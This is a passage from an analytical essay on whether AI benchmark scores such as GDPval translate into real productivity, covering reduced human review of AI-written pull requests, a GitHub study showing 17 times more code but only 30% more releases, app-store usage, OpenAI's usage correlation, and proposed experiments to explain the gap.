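The GDPval formula assumes that someone reviews every deliverable and notices every bad one. At this company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

In absolute numbers, humans reviewed about twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests with written comments from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while many more reviewers approved changes without commenting.

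He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught most of the problems. But these measures don't cover security holes, failures that customers run into, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

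Light review also seems common outside companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. Some of these may be small changes that project owners made and merged themselves. Still, an estimate of savings that includes 109 minutes of expert review doesn't describe people who work with so little review, who save more time than the formula predicts and accept more risk.

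### From code to software that people use

A company's pull requests are still an early step towards the finished software its customers use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

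The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

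With AI, these developers produced 17 times as much code and 30% more releases. Neither count measures productivity exactly, since one release can contain far more than another, but the increase in code clearly doesn't mean they finished 17 times as much software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simple version with equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, multiplying the code by *x* multiplies the finished output by

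(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code multiplies output by 1.21, and ten times as much code multiplies it by 1.26. More code can't raise output beyond that, because output is then limited by how much people can review, combine and release. Amdahl's law implies a similar limit for AI research.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

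The study has limits that probably make the gap look larger than it is. As Quartz (2026) points out, code written today may not ship for weeks or months, and the data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, which doesn't appear in app stores even if it saves an accounts department ten hours a week. Developers also chose when to start using AI and may have done so at the beginning of an ambitious project, although the researchers found no sign of the developers' output rising beforehand.

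### Does a higher score lead to more use?

In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), OpenAI's economists compared GDPval scores with customers' use of the company's models. They grouped the GDPval tasks by the department that would do them, such as engineering or marketing, then checked whether departments where GPT‑5.6 had improved most over GPT‑5.5 also sent a faster-growing share of their requests to OpenAI's most advanced models.

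Departments with larger gains on GDPval showed a weak tendency toward faster usage growth, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. The gains therefore account for about 12% of the differences in usage growth. With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship at all. The relationship could also be stronger than it looks. If the economists used the 220 public tasks, each department has only about 12 on average, and the noise in such small samples would make any real relationship look weaker.

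OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out other influences on it. Even a perfect forecast of usage wouldn't show that customers get more done. Someone who has to ask three times for a correct spreadsheet sends more requests than a colleague who gets one on the first attempt. A model's share of a department's requests can also rise because IT staff made it the default.

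Between April and November, the average business user's requests to advanced models rose to 3.5 times their earlier level, but requests to all models rose to only 1.4 times. Much of the growth in advanced-model requests therefore seems to come from people switching from other models. That is some evidence that they find the advanced models more useful, especially where they pay for each request. To learn whether switching improved their work, OpenAI would need to know what happened to the answers, such as how many spreadsheets went to a client and how many hours someone spent correcting them.

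### Why might a good score produce so little?

OpenAI has called the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang", and wants to close it by giving more people access and helping them use AI more effectively. This explanation assumes that the scores are accurate and that customers have yet to make full use of AI. It suits a company that sells AI, but the software company's experience gives it some support, since developers there gained much more after months of use than at the start.

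Other evidence points to limits at later stages. At the same company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests of the same size, which is consistent with reviewers having too much to read. The small gains in older projects suggest that AI also struggles with unfamiliar systems and unwritten rules. In the app stores, the limit may be a lack of demand for the products.

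The test may also have overstated what the model can do. Maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and changing a company's habits would not make those patches good. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks within one job, which an average does not show. In its own research, OpenAI found that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models to users.

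More than one of these explanations is probably true, but they call for different remedies. A firm that is short of reviewers should hire some, while a firm whose agent makes subtle mistakes should use it less. Experiments could tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few reviewers | Give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams | Those teams finish more work |
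| Missing context | Write a full brief for a random half of ordinary tasks | The agent's work is usable much more often in that half |
| Slow reorganisation | Let a group use one unchanged model for a year | The group's gains keep growing |
| An overstated score | Have experts check winning GDPval deliverables line by line | Many of them turn out to be unusable |

The third experiment is the one He and colleagues' data can't replace. The researchers tried to separate the effects of new models and practice, but a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Their records also don't show which model each developer used.

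An accounting firm could answer most of these questions with one trial. It would randomly assign its ordinary tasks to staff working without AI, with an agent given the usual short request, or with an agent given a complete GDPval-style brief. It would time the work, the review and the repairs, then count the errors found over the next six months. These measurements would replace all the assumed numbers in the formula.

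Such a trial would be particularly useful outside software, because most of the evidence here comes from software. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Programmers can run their code and reverse a bad change within minutes, but an error in a budget may go unnoticed until the money runs out.
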